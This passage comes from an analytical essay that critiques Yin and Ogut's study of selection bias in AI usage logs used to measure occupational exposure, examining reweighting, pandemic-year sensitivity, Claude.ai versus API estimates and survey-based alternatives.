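| Claude composite, February 2026 usage | −0.155 | −0.001 |
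| Claude composite, reweighted | −0.010 | −0.020 |
| Copilot | −0.191 | −0.161 |
| Copilot, reweighted | −0.110 | −0.036 |

Yin and Ogut's headline result is that the estimates differ by a factor of 1.9 (−0.222 versus −0.116), but this covers only the eight scores they hadn't reweighted. When all ten scores are included, the factor is 22.

The two estimates behind the 1.9 both come from Claude.ai, 14 months apart. The rankings of occupations at the two dates had a correlation of 0.85, but 42% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the ranking. Massenkoff and McCrory defend their score partly by noting that other reasonable ways of building it give almost the same ranking. A high rank correlation doesn't guarantee a similar regression result, so it would be better to rerun the regression for each choice.

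Switching from one score to another also changes the sample, because some scores lack data for many occupations. The number of records ranges from 8.6 million to 12.3 million, and the records missing for the composite and Copilot scores are disproportionately from people with degrees.

### Do chat and the API give opposite results?

Yin and Ogut state that all ten employment estimates are negative and that scores from Claude.ai and the API have opposite signs. Both statements are correct because they refer to different sets of regressions.

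The ten negative estimates include the API's raw conversation shares, at −0.144 and −0.152. Yin and Ogut also rebuilt the composite using conversations from only one product at a time. With Claude.ai data, the estimates were −0.087, −0.098 and −0.076 for the three dates they tested. With API data, they were +0.015, +0.041 and +0.055, none statistically distinguishable from zero. These regressions used between 4.5 and 5.8 million records, fewer than any of those that produced the ten negative estimates.

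The Claude.ai and API estimates have opposite signs, but those signs depend on which years are included. Without 2020 and 2021, the Claude.ai estimates become positive at all three dates, while the API estimates become negative at two of them. None of these six estimates is statistically significant. The results therefore don't show that exposure through chat reduces employment and exposure through the API increases it.

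Yin and Ogut attribute the difference in signs to the two products' users, since both products run on the same models and use the same classifier. But API records are single exchanges instead of whole conversations, which could change the mix of tasks even if the users were identical.

### The pandemic and other weak points

The main results also depend on the pandemic years. Without them, the composite's estimate shrinks from −0.139 to −0.003. This is probably because many people in jobs that require physical presence lost work in 2020 and 2021, while programmers and analysts mostly kept theirs. Highly exposed occupations therefore looked unusually strong before 2023. As the other jobs recovered, this advantage disappeared, which appears in the regression as a loss of employment in exposed jobs.

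Yin and Ogut report that the spread between scores hardly changes when they exclude the pandemic years, with a ratio of 1.8. Their full results don't support this. Without those years, the estimates for the eight scores they hadn't reweighted range from −0.001 to −0.162. The choice of score still matters, but the 1.9 ratio is not a stable measure of how much.

A difference-in-differences estimate is also hard to interpret as an effect of AI if the occupations were already diverging before 2023. Yin and Ogut contradict themselves on whether they were. They report in one passage that none of seven scores shows diverging trends before 2023, but six do in their robustness checks.

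The 13.1 million records provide less evidence than their number suggests, because everyone in an occupation has the same score and the data cover only 553 occupations. If technology companies cut back on hiring for reasons unrelated to AI, many programmers are affected at once. Yin and Ogut's usual margins of error allow for shocks shared by people in the same state, but not for those shared by people in the same occupation. In a check that allowed for shocks within 22 broad occupational groups, none of nine estimates was statistically significant. This is a demanding test with so few groups, but it suggests the main results are less certain than they look.

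Some findings depend less on the choice of score. When Yin and Ogut replaced the exposure measure in the payroll study of young workers with Claude's API shares, the estimated decline in the most exposed fifth of occupations shrank from 10% to 7.6%.

### What reweighting does to the scores

Yin and Ogut's remedy is to divide each occupation's score by its representation:

reweighted score = score / ψ = E + η/ψ + u/ψ

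If there were no selection within occupations, reweighting would leave true exposure plus random error. Reweighting shrank the employment estimate by 93% for the Claude composite, from −0.139 to −0.010, and by 42% for Copilot, from −0.191 to −0.110. It also weakened the relationship with projected job growth. Before reweighting, a composite score one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.70 percentage points less growth over the decade. After reweighting, the difference was 0.38 points.

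Yin and Ogut expected the larger correction for Claude, because its mix of conversations matches the workforce less closely than Copilot's scores do. But without the pandemic years, reweighting moves the Claude estimate further from zero (from −0.003 to −0.020) and shrinks the Copilot estimate by 78%. The reweighted Claude estimate for all years is also imprecise, with a margin of error of about ±0.09.

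Their own formula raises another problem. Before running the regressions, they divided every score by its standard deviation, so a score that exaggerates exposure by the same factor everywhere would give the same estimate as an accurate one. The formula then simplifies to:

estimate = β × (standard deviation of E) × r

Here r is the correlation between the score and true exposure. Under the formula, if reweighting makes the estimate 93% smaller, r must have fallen by 93%, which would make the reweighted score a much worse measure of exposure. Otherwise, the original estimate picked up something other than AI, such as the recovery from the pandemic, a possibility the formula excludes. Either way, the 93% does not measure how much of an AI effect came from selection.

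The correction also doesn't suit Massenkoff and McCrory's score, which is the share of working time spent on covered tasks, with some tasks counted at half weight. The score can't exceed 100%, so doubling the number of Claude conversations about programming wouldn't double the programmers' 75%. Dividing that 75% by 9.4, the ratio for computing as a whole, gives 8%. An occupation with 2% exposure and a ψ of 0.08 would rise to 25% and overtake the programmers.

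Before reweighting, statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries ranked among the most exposed occupations. Afterwards, the top occupations were customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers, which employ many people but have few chatbot conversations. Their place in the ranking partly reflects the size of their occupations, though some of these workers may well be highly exposed.

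Selection does affect observed exposure in another way, through the minimum amount of use a task needs to be counted. If few cooks use Claude, their tasks may never reach that threshold, in which case their score is zero. Reweighting can't fix this, because zero divided by any ψ is still zero.

For a score that is simply a share of conversations, reweighting removes all the information about AI:

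share of conversations / (share of conversations / share of employment) = share of employment

Computing falls from 32% to 3.4%, and food preparation rises from 0.7% to 8.8%. Yin and Ogut acknowledge this, and in the regressions they reweight only the composite and Copilot scores. But it undermines one of their examples, which divides an imaginary $10 billion retraining fund between occupations. Allocating the fund by Claude conversations sends $3.87 billion to well-paid occupations where most workers have degrees. Their alternative allocates it by employment, which doesn't take AI use into account at all.

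### What the bounds assume

Yin and Ogut treat the original and reweighted estimates as the two ends of a range, because reweighting can't remove selection within occupations. If a score were one standard deviation higher, projected growth would be 0.38 to 0.70 points lower. For employment, the range is 0.01 to 0.14 points.

The true effect lies in this range only if selection within occupations distorts the estimate in the same direction as selection between them. This is plausible if early users choose the most rewarding tasks and also tend to work in the most suitable occupations. But customer service staff might use Claude for the emails they still write themselves, while their employers automate phone calls through products the logs don't cover. Claude conversations would then underrepresent the work that AI is replacing, and the true effect on employment could be larger than 0.14 points.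 Yin and Ogut acknowledge that nobody can check this assumption with the data companies currently release.

Reweighting also can't recover people who are missing from the logs. If a translation agency replaces half its translators with AI, the ones who were replaced stop having work conversations about translation. The remaining ones may use Claude to polish their drafts, so the log would show AI helping translators. Yin and Ogut therefore think usage data capture how AI helps current users better than how it replaces workers.

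### Is actual use the right thing to measure?

An employment study may need some of what Yin and Ogut remove as bias. A technology that nobody uses is unlikely to change employment much, and programmers do use AI more than cooks. Capability rubrics miss much of this variation in use. When Bick and colleagues compared several exposure scores with their survey, the scores explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations. Clerical jobs in particular had high predicted exposure but low adoption.

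The survey gives a rough idea of how much of Claude's skew reflects real adoption. In late 2024, 54.7% of computing workers and 9.6% of food preparation workers had used AI at work, a ratio of about 6. The ratio of their ψ values on Claude.ai is about 120, though those conversations are from February 2026 and the adoption ratio may have changed by then. Higher adoption among computing workers therefore explains a factor of about 6. The remaining factor of about 20 reflects everything else, including how often people use AI, which product they choose and whether the conversations come from workers in those occupations. Using the raw conversation shares keeps the whole factor of 120, while reweighting removes all of it, including the part that reflects real adoption.

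Product choice probably explains much of the rest. Only 12.3% of people who used AI at work in late 2024 used Claude, compared with 73.1% for ChatGPT. Massenkoff and McCrory say that their method could easily include usage data from other companies. Adding that data would help if the platforms' biases differed, but not if programmers were overrepresented on all of them.

In Anthropic's survey, Claude users in occupations with higher observed exposure said AI could do more of their tasks. This offers some support for the measure, but regular Claude users may not be typical of their occupations.

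Replacing the logs with a survey that includes non-users avoids much of the selection problem, but it unexpectedly reversed the result in Yin and Ogut's study. When they scored occupations by workers' reports of AI use at work, those with use one standard deviation higher had projected job growth 1.67 percentage points higher, instead of 0.70 points lower. The margin of error was about 0.9 points either way, so the relationship is clearly positive for the occupations in the survey, though it covered only 270. Occupations that use a lot of AI may also be growing for other reasons, such as demand for software, so even an accurate measure of adoption isn't enough to show what AI does to employment.

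Comparing AI users with non-users in similar jobs helps show whether AI has affected how workers fare. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including people who don't use AI, and linked their answers to official records of earnings and hours. They found no effect on average earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch, and could rule out one larger than 2%. Users were more likely to have changed occupation, often moving into better-paid work, but too few moved to raise average earnings.

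Humlum and Vestergaard also found that employment of young workers in exposed occupations had declined in Denmark, as it had in the United States, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. This is evidence against the idea that employers were replacing young staff with their own chatbots, at least by the end of 2024, before AI agents came into wide use.

Comparing adopters with non-adopters would miss any effect that the two groups share. If clients start translating documents themselves with ChatGPT, a translation agency that has never used AI may lose as much work as one that uses it every day.
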